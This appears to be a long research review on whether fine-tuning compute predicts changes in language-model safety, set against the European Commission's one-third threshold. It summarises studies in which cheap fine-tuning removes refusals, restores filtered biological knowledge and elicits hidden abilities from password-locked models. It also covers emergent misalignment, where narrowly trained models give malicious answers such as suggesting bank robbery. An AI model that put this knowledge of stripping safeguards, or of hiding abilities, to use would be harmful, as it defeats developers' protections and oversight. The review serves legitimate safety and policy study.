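| Evaluation reported by Nexairi | Kimi K2.5 | Not given | Under $500 | Refusals: 100% to 5% | About 1 in 10,000 at most |

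The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Volkov gives 1.4 trillion pretraining tokens for the largest first-generation Llama, and using that number would raise the Llama 2 ratios by about 40 percent. Several of the studies used LoRA, which needs somewhat fewer operations per token than the calculation assumes. The figure for Lermen and colleagues is the least certain, because both the length and the number of passes are guesses. But even if they had spent their whole $200 on an A100 at $2 an hour, running at peak speed, the ratio would have been only about 1 in 7,500.

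Even so, all of the runs are far below the European Commission's threshold of one third. The highest estimate in the table, for Kimi K2.5, is less than 1/3,000 of that threshold. An attacker's failed attempts also use compute, but counting the training in all 40 TamperBench trials, each at maximum length, raises the ratio for Llama 3 8B to only about 1 in 11,000.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem either. The small fine-tuning job in the earlier worked example has a ratio of 1 in 10 million, which is higher than that of either Llama 2 run by Qi and colleagues. A threshold low enough to catch those runs would also catch nearly every company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents.

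### Have larger models needed a larger share?

The table lists a higher ratio for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than for the 7-billion-parameter one, but this doesn't show that the larger model needed a higher ratio. Lermen and colleagues chose to use about 5,000 examples and did not report that fewer would have failed. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter models for 25 passes through the data and their 13-billion-parameter models for only 15. Fine-tuning therefore used a smaller share of the pretraining compute for the larger Llama 2, which still refused no more often than the smaller one. Volkov needed nine times as many minutes to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters, so fine-tuning used nearly the same share of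 pretraining compute for both.

TamperBench reports similar results. In a smaller set of experiments, with 30 trials instead of 40, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models with LoRA on 64 harmful examples. Llama 3 70B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. With the most damaging method in the benchmark, the two Qwen3 models scored nearly the same, at 0.88 and 0.89.

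So there is no sign that larger models have needed a larger share. They need more operations in total, but about the same amount of text has been enough. The evidence is thin because it covers few large models and none of these experiments tested for the smallest run that would work at each size.

### What a worst-case search leaves open

Nearly all these researchers set out to remove refusals and picked their data for that purpose. TamperBench also ran 40 trials for each pair and reported only the most harmful one that stayed within the cap. Results found this way can show that a small amount of compute is enough to remove refusals, but not how often a small fine-tuning run does so.

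This limits what the results mean for the one-third rule. They show that a modification far below the threshold can change a model's refusals significantly. A regulator would also want to know what proportion of modifications below the threshold do so, and estimating that would require a sample of the fine-tuning that hospitals, banks and software firms actually carry out.

The studies also provide little evidence about the other two kinds of safety-relevant change. Scores on general tests mostly stayed about the same, which suggests that fine-tuning exposed abilities the models already had rather than adding new ones, but those tests don't measure hazardous knowledge. The studies also don't examine what the models do unprompted. Every run used very little compute, so the studies provide no evidence on whether a modification that uses a third of the original compute will always change a model's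 refusals.

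## Does longer fine-tuning weaken refusals more than shorter fine-tuning?

Longer fine-tuning usually weakens refusals more, but only up to a point. When researchers keep the model, data and method fixed and train for longer, refusals tend to weaken early on, and then the effect levels off or reverses. Changing the data, the starting model or the training method can affect refusals far more than changing the length of training. Most of these experiments use harmless data, unlike the studies that set out to remove refusals.

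### Training for longer

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two datasets of everyday instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. They used 14,624 examples from each dataset and excluded anything related to safety. Each run made five passes, or epochs, through the data, and they saved a copy of the model after each one. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the examples, producing 100 fine-tuned copies. A follow-up experiment added 50 more.

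Each copy then answered 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal test, and a second model judged whether each answer complied. The compliance rate, roughly the reverse of the refusal rate, rose substantially above the original model's for both models and both datasets. With further epochs, it either kept rising or stayed at the higher level.

Changing only the random seed also made a noticeable difference. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73 percent of the requests after four epochs on Dolly under one seed and 82 percent under another, with the same data, settings and compute. Part of such a gap comes from the test itself, since models usually generate text partly at random and the same fine-tuned model scores somewhat differently each time it is tested. A researcher who compares one three-epoch run with one four-epoch run could easily mistake this noise for an effect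 of the extra training.

This noise may be one reason earlier studies disagreed. Fraser and colleagues point out that Qi and colleagues reported a small fall in harmfulness between one and five epochs, while Lyu and colleagues found a general rise. The direction of the change can also depend on who runs the training. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same data through OpenAI's paid service, the model complied with fewer unsafe requests than before, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

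The number of examples also matters, but its effect is not linear. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that refusals barely changed after 100 to 200 examples but had changed markedly by 1,000. In one of two models, using more than 1,000 examples weakened the effect.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), the share of harmful replies generally rose in the first two epochs of fine-tuning and fell in the later ones. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets for five epochs, trying four settings for each pair of model and dataset. They gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts and scored the answers with Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or harmful. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter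 models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average. The researchers say the reason for the recovery is still unclear.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of longer fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model differed between datasets. On one dataset, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose early but had largely fallen back by step 300 (a step is one update of the weights). On another, it was still high after 1,000 steps. Stopping early is therefore not always safer, because a short run can end near the peak in harmful compliance and a longer one after it has fallen.

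### Why the early damage might accelerate

A theoretical result gives one reason to expect a steep rise at the start. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider a model whose safety depends mainly on a small number of directions in weight space. Moving the weights along those directions quickly changes the model's answers to safety-related prompts, while moving them in other directions changes little. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task, such as mathematics, may at first move the weights only in these other directions.

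The push doesn't stay harmless, because its direction changes as the weights move. The effect resembles a car that starts with no sideways speed but accelerates sideways at a steady rate, so that its sideways distance grows with the square of time. In the same way, the shift along the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as γt², where t is the training time and γ measures how strongly the task bends the path toward those directions. The damage grows at least with the square of that shift, multiplied by λ, which measures how sensitive the directions are. Together these give

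damage ≥ constant × λ × γ² × t⁴

early in training. Damage here means the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on safety-related prompts, that is, how far their output probabilities have moved apart. Doubling the training time multiplies the lower bound by 16.

This is a dose-response curve, but γ and λ differ between tasks and models. If γ is ten times as large for one task as for another, the bound is 100 times as high after the same amount of training. The task with the smaller γ would need about 3.2 times as much training to reach the same bound. So a regulator who knows only t can't work out the damage, even if the theory is exactly right.

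The formula is also derived mathematically for an idealized model, not fitted to measured refusals. It assumes the original model meets its safety objectives perfectly. It covers only the early phase, so it doesn't contradict the later plateaus and recoveries.

### The same amount of training on different data

Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuning runs with matched compute on Llama-3.1-8B. They built four datasets, each with 100 harmless prompts and the same 100 harmless answers, and trained on each for 250 steps. The datasets differed in how inclined the model was to refuse the prompts before fine-tuning. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned model's replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

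| Training prompts refused before fine-tuning | Average harm score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The original model scored 1.01. After the same training on the prompts in their ordinary wording, it scored 1.00, so that run did no measurable damage. Wang and colleagues used only one seed, so the small gap between 1.62 and 1.72 could well be noise, but the difference between the first and last rows is much larger.

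Their explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a change in behavior as well as a set of answers. Training on a helpful answer to a harmless prompt should do little to change the model's refusals if it already answers that prompt. But if it would have refused, the same answer trains it to comply, and this habit can carry over to requests it should refuse.

However, the initial refusal rate doesn't determine the outcome by itself. In another experiment, the model initially refused 94 percent of the prompts in one dataset and 91 percent in another. After 300 steps on the first dataset, it failed to refuse 5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 69 percent after 300 steps on the second. Wang and colleagues think the first dataset let the model learn a narrow rule about the training prompts without changing its other refusals. They can't yet tell in advance whether a given dataset will allow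 this.

The mix of examples also affects how much refusals weaken. In runs with the same number of steps, each on a set of 1,000 harmless examples, raising the share of prompts designed to trigger refusals from 10 to 50 percent increased harmful compliance only from 11 to 15 percent. Compliance reached 72 percent when these prompts made up 90 percent of the set, and 94 percent when they made up all of it.

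In a follow-up experiment, Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own replies to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on those replies. The model trained on the same questions for the same number of epochs, but its compliance with unsafe requests rose much less than after training on the original answers. After one epoch on its own Dolly answers, it complied less than before fine-tuning. Training for five epochs is therefore not enough to cause the damage, most of which seems to come from the new content in the original answers or its format.

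### Different starting models and training methods

The same data can also affect models to different degrees depending on their earlier safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports an experiment that fine-tuned three versions of a Llama 3 model on the same 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The standard version then complied with 75.4 percent of harmful requests. Two versions with different safety training had refused every harmful request before fine-tuning, but complied with 85.7 and 59.6 percent afterward.

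These results differ greatly from those of Wang and colleagues, who also trained a Llama 3 model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples but found no damage. The number of examples can't explain the difference, since both experiments used 100. The cause may be that *When Safety Routing Breaks* adjusted every weight in this experiment, whereas Wang and colleagues used LoRA, or that the two studies scored the replies differently.

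A defense during training can change the outcome even more. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples for 600 steps, once with a defense called SafeHold and once without it. The company running the service selects eight harmful prompts in advance. At every step, SafeHold penalizes the model for moving away from its original reaction to these prompts and trains it to give a complete refusal.

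On three tests of harmful programming requests, the original models complied with an average of 52 percent of requests. After training on harmful data, that average rose to 95 percent without the defense and fell to 23 percent with it. Tian and colleagues also estimated the probability that each model would begin its reply with a refusal. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across the original models, from 0.03 to 0.07 after training without the defense, and from 0.34 to 0.77 after training with it.

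Both runs had the same amount of harmful training, but the protected run used more compute because SafeHold processes its eight prompts at every step. It still weakened refusals less. With SafeHold, longer training also weakened refusals less than shorter training, the reverse of the usual pattern. The protected models' average harmful compliance was 36 percent after 300 steps and 23 percent after 600, and it fell for all five models on all three tests.

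In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained three early models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe replies to harmful requests. A few hundred of these examples, about 3 percent of the data, made the models substantially safer with little effect on their general ability. Adding too many made them refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

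Those models had only been pretrained, so they had no earlier safety training to lose. The study therefore shows how little data it takes to teach a model to refuse, but it doesn't test how well that data would protect refusals the model already has. Qi and colleagues came closer to testing that with their mix of refusals and harmful examples.

### When a model only looks unsafe, or only looks safe

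All these comparisons depend on the safety score, and fine-tuning can distort that score without changing what the model is willing to help with. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed this with ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. After training on it, some models answered nearly everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter gives the user no dangerous information.

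The table lists the share of replies that Llama Guard classified as harmful. The results for each dataset come from the version of the model that did best on the task.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k (science questions with reasoning) | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
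| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ (true-or-false questions) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Much of the damage that ARC appears to do to the Qwen models is probably a judging error, so it is weak evidence that a tiny run can do great damage. By these numbers, ARC is by far the most dangerous dataset for those models, even though it is the smallest and five passes through it involve less text than one pass through Science10k. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether the replies still make sense, for example by measuring their perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly.

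Other scoring rules have the opposite problem. Tian and colleagues count empty, truncated or unrelated replies as failed attacks, so a model that can no longer write would look safe. Wang and colleagues trained a model to give the same refusal to every prompt. It got a perfect safety score on 520 harmful requests, but it also refused all 200 harmless instructions in a separate test. The unprotected models in the SafeHold study failed in both ways. They complied with 95 percent of harmful programming requests and fully refused 59 percent of the harmless prompts in another test, compared with 4 percent for the original models.

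A model can also answer a dangerous question safely without refusing, by explaining the risks and suggesting where to get help. Or it can comply but produce nothing useful. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asked for insults to use against a relative at dinner. The fine-tuned Llama model replied with a harmless remark about the economy and the fine-tuned Mistral model with a list of insults, but the SORRY-Bench judge counted both as compliance.

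A reply can start as a refusal and still turn harmful. Tian and colleagues examined 32 requests for which a fine-tuned model had at least a 90 percent probability of opening with a refusal, and for 22 of them the model went on to give harmful content. Wang and colleagues measured harmful compliance by checking for phrases such as "I cannot". That method would probably count many replies like those 22 as refusals, so they also had a judge model rate the content.

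This distinction may help explain why Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw recovery with longer training while Fraser and colleagues did not. Fraser and colleagues measured compliance, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly measured harmful content. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both for Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on Alpaca data, harmful content decreased between the first and fifth epochs, but compliance increased overall.

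The choice of test questions can have a similar effect. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful replies than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of clearly malicious prompts from another test.

### What compute explains about refusals

Within one fine-tuning setup, the amount of training explains part of the change in refusals. The first epochs usually weaken refusals the most, and a run of a few steps often weakens them less than a run of a few hundred. A developer who knows the setup could plot refusal rate against training length by testing the model at several points during training. But those tests measure refusals directly, so the compute figure then adds little information.

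When training setups differ, compute doesn't reliably predict which of two runs on the same model will weaken safety more. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 8,500 science questions, and its share of harmful replies fell from 5.1 to 3.6 percent. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 100 harmless examples that it was inclined to refuse, and its average harm score rose from 1.01 to 2.03. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but they moved in opposite directions. Even if the best version of the science model came after a single pass through the data, its training involved more than ten times as much text.

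Both runs were far below the European Commission's one-third threshold. If Llama-3.1-8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, five passes through the science questions used at most about 1/290,000 of its pretraining compute. The smaller run used roughly 1/60,000,000, assuming 250 tokens per example. Both count as minor modifications under the one-third rule, although only one weakened the model's refusals. Like the safety-removal studies, these experiments did not test fine-tuning near the threshold.

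## Do dangerous capabilities follow fine-tuning compute?

Dangerous capabilities follow fine-tuning compute more closely than refusals do, but mainly when the model has to learn something new. A model that refuses to explain how a toxin works may well have learned about toxins in pretraining, in which case fine-tuning only has to change whether it answers. If the pretraining data didn't cover toxins, fine-tuning must also teach the facts, which takes relevant text and practice. A test score can rise because fine-tuning taught the model something new or because it elicited an ability the model already had, and the two can take very different amounts of compute.

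### Bringing out a hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. This meant they knew exactly which abilities were hidden. They then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

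For tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single worked solution often recovered most of the locked ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Examples from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password, but examples from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest.

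When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, performance stayed below the hidden level no matter how many the researchers used.

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each attempt. One version ran for 50 rounds, generated 32,000 attempts in total and trained on the best 3,200. It recovered most of the programming ability, but a single good example could do the same with far less computation. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

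These locks were artificial, and a lock installed by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. In a toy test, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked later, though still not many. Greenblatt and colleagues also excluded very large fine-tuning runs that teach new abilities, so their results apply only to eliciting abilities a model already has.

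### Teaching a model what it never read

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens to study a model that really lacks hazardous knowledge. Their stronger filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8 percent of the total. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about such threats, but showed no visible loss of general knowledge.

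The researchers then tried to teach the missing material. They fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects, which took about 17 hours on two chips. The models still showed substantial resistance. The compute ratio is

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055 percent, or about 1 in 1,800.

That ratio is 250 times the highest estimated for the TamperBench runs that removed refusals, but most of the gap comes from the model's short pretraining. The run used only about nine times as many tokens as the longest run TamperBench allowed, and its ratio would be about 1 in 49,000 on a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens.

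Another experiment in the study separates teaching from elicitation more cleanly. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the same settings on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the filtered models' scores on biological threats didn't change. They also ran the Wikipedia fine-tuning on models that had been trained on the hazardous text and then protected with circuit breaking, which is further training meant to scramble a model's internal processing of that text. The defense quickly became ineffective. The same fine-tuning on unrelated text therefore restored the hazardous knowledge only in models that had already learned it.

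Reaching the European Commission's one-third threshold on these models would take 183 billion tokens. The study's collection of hazardous-subject papers has roughly 150 million, so a modifier would have to go through it about 1,200 times. O'Brien and colleagues expect data, not compute, to be an attacker's main obstacle. Anyone who can run 100 fine-tuning steps can run several thousand at little extra cost, but creating the research datasets and tests their study relies on cost more than $200,000.

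A filtered model can also get the missing knowledge without any training. When the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A search tool could therefore restore part of the capability at a compute ratio of zero. (The person using it could also look up the paper directly, which limits how much help the model adds.)

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a capability at low cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans. Fine-tuning on sequences from the removed virus families restored the lost performance.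 The cost rose with model size, reaching about $80 of chip time for the largest models, which had 3 billion parameters.

The protein models may have recovered so easily because they were fine-tuned on nearly the same task they were tested on, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models were fine-tuned on papers and tested on exam questions. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute notes that undoing filtering often takes significantly more fine-tuning compute than undoing safeguards added after pretraining, but concludes that filtering isn't necessarily durable.

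### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues used the company's own reinforcement-learning system to fine-tune the 120-billion-parameter version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They wanted to know whether the fine-tuned model would reach the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

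They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time who could not train such a model from scratch. They don't report the number of operations or the amount spent, so the compute ratio is unknown. Even the low end of that budget, $1 million, is 2,000 times the $500 that researchers reportedly needed to remove most of Kimi K2.5's refusals.

The biology training combined specialist questions, practice with a web browser and examples that taught the model not to refuse. For hacking, the model practiced on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The table compares the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

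| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biological threats | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
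| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

Fine-tuning raised many of the biology scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used the browser. The model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in lab protocols, even after training on data made specifically for that skill.

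In hacking, the score on professional challenges rose so little that the change could be noise. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning couldn't raise the score by removing refusals. The browser didn't help much either, because the model didn't use it in 74 percent of attempts and found useful information in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. The model had already had extensive training in such skills, and a few hundred more puzzles barely improved them. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added no more than four percentage points.

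The experiment may underestimate what an attacker could do. The training sets were small, and the hacking set had no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. OpenAI had also cut some of the biology data used in pretraining by about half, and the researchers didn't test whether restoring it would help. They suspect it might not help much, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without the cut. The comparison with other open-weight models is uneven because only gpt-oss received the additional training.

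According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. That conclusion applies to a model from mid-2025, and a more capable starting model could reach a dangerous level with the same fine-tuning or with none.

Similar tests have accompanied newer releases. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active per token. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study to elicit the model's worst-case capabilities, along with internal tests and checks by four outside organizations. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it announced that it would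 not release its next model's weights until outside safety testing was complete.

Tse and colleagues argue that every open-weight release should require a worst-case fine-tuning test. Such a test shows what a particular training effort can achieve, but a model that passes may still fail against an attacker with better data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each model with those already available could also miss a gradual rise to a dangerous level, if each release is only slightly more capable than the last.

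### Scaling laws for fine-tuning

Research on ordinary tasks gives a more precise picture of how performance grows with training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization and found that the results fit

L = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

L is the model's prediction error on the task, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and X is another factor, such as the number of parameters. E is the error that remains no matter how much data the model gets. The researchers estimated A, α, β and E from the results for each task.

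For full fine-tuning on English-German translation, β was 0.15. Doubling the number of examples therefore multiplies the removable part of the error by 2^−0.15, or about 0.90. Halving that part takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as many examples. For summarization β was only 0.087, and the same improvement would take about 2,900 times as many. (Both figures extend the curves beyond the range of data the researchers tested.)

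The law also measures fine-tuning by the number of examples, D, not the number of operations. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on its data many times and kept the best version, so a run could use more compute without increasing D. The law supports the idea that new data improves a skill steadily, but the improvement per operation depends on the task and on how often the data repeats.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how much small additions after pretraining could improve a model. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute the original model would have needed to reach the same score. Most of the techniques had gains above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

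| Technique | Fine-tuning compute as share of original | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | None | More than 9 on many tests |
| Learning to use a web browser | About 0.01% | More than 13 on factual questions |
| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 solutions | About 0.05% | More than 26 in mathematics |
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | About 0.1% | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
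| Learning to follow instructions from human feedback | About 0.31% | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 10% | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics |

Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from other researchers' results and have little confidence in any single figure. They found that larger gains tended to cost more, but the extra cost sometimes came from using the model rather than training it. For example, picking the best of 100 solutions makes each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce, and a measure of training compute doesn't include that cost.

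### Reinforcement learning

The best evidence that compute predicts capability comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how the share of mathematics problems a model solves grows with training. They fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

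R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share solved after compute C, R_0 is the starting share, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, training with three times C_mid gives 75 percent of the possible gain, and nine times C_mid gives 90 percent.

In their largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted those from the next 50,000. Nothing comparable exists for refusals, which can weaken early in fine-tuning and then recover.

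The constants depend on the training method, though. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling A from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that looked better in small runs would fall behind in large ones. So, as in the chess experiments, we can't tell from compute alone which of two differently trained models improved more.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that predictions from fitted curves were highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute used to fit them, but varied more in coding and planning. Hacking is probably more like coding and planning than mathematics, so forecasts of dangerous capabilities may be less reliable than the mathematics results suggest. The curves also leave out side effects, such as a tendency to seek reward.

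Fine-tuning can produce large capability gains below the one-third threshold. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute, about a ninth of the threshold.

### Is compute a better guide to capability than to refusals?

For a skill the model is still learning, in a setup the developer has already measured, compute is clearly a better guide to capability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference between knowledge and behavior. Precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, so a model trained without that part has to learn them. Being toxic or complying with harmful requests doesn't require such knowledge. Other researchers have had less success preventing that kind of behavior by filtering the training data.

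A small fine-tuning run is therefore some evidence that a model hasn't learned a large new body of hazardous knowledge, provided that the knowledge was missing before the run. O'Brien and colleagues knew it was missing because they had controlled the pretraining data. A company that downloads someone else's model usually can't check this, and a low test score doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. The password-locked models performed poorly without the password, yet fine-tuning on one good example could restore most of a hidden ability.

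The protein models are harder to reconcile with the claim, because fine-tuning that cost about $80 restored an ability that filtering had removed. The gpt-oss hacking experiment is a counterexample in the other direction. A leading lab made a serious effort, but the scores barely changed because a few hundred puzzles couldn't fix the model's main weaknesses.

To estimate a change in capability from compute, a regulator would also need to know what the original model could do at its best and what data the modifier used. Even with that information, one third of the original compute looks too high as a threshold for more than minor capability changes. The training on cleaned scientific text used about 10 percent of the original compute, and its gain in mathematics was larger than a 67-fold increase in training compute would produce.

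## Can a small fine-tuning run change how a model tends to behave?

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of bad work in one narrow subject can change how a model behaves in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called the effect emergent misalignment, and their work later appeared in *Nature*.

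A small fine-tuning run can change how a model tends to behave while leaving its refusals largely intact. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such a model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions. A developer who tested only the refusal rate could therefore miss the problem.

### The same questions with right and wrong answers

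The insecure-code dataset consists of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contains a security flaw. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, then looked for it in eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, using three random seeds.

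They then asked every copy 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

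| The 6,000 training examples | Result on the test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct code or correct advice | No emergent misalignment |
| Insecure code | Misalignment, but less than from wrong advice |
| Obviously wrong advice | Misalignment, to a similar degree in all eight subjects |
| Subtly wrong advice | Slightly more misalignment than from obviously wrong advice |
| Health advice, 25% of it subtly wrong | Misalignment appears |
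| Code, 75% of it insecure | Mild misalignment appears |

In each subject, the runs on right and wrong answers used the same model, questions and number of examples, so their compute was nearly equal (the answers may have differed slightly in length). Only training on the wrong answers caused misalignment, so no compute threshold could separate the harmful runs from the harmless ones.

The compute ratio for GPT-4o is unknown because OpenAI has not published the model's size or training compute. As an illustration, 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each contain 3 million tokens. If a model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on those examples once would use one five-millionth of the original compute. Reaching the European Commission's one-third threshold would take about 1.7 million times as much fine-tuning compute.

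The mixtures in the last two rows also had 6,000 examples each, and only the share of bad answers varied. Even that share doesn't reliably predict misalignment, which took three times as much bad data to appear with code as with health advice.

Emergent misalignment doesn't seem to come from weakening a model's safety training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, all in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

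They suggest instead that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious, and that training on bad answers makes the model act as one of these. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced internal features that control the effect to web documents about villains and domination. If this explanation is right, so little training is enough because the fine-tuning elicits a character the model has already learned, much as a single worked solution restored the password-locked models' programming ability.

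### Smaller models and shorter runs

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting that still produces emergent misalignment. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and found it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that one of Turner's 14-billion-parameter models reached 40 percent misalignment while 99 percent of its answers stayed coherent.

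Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with a LoRA adapter of rank one, the smallest possible rank, on a single weight matrix. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training such an adapter adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of the matrix's 25 million.

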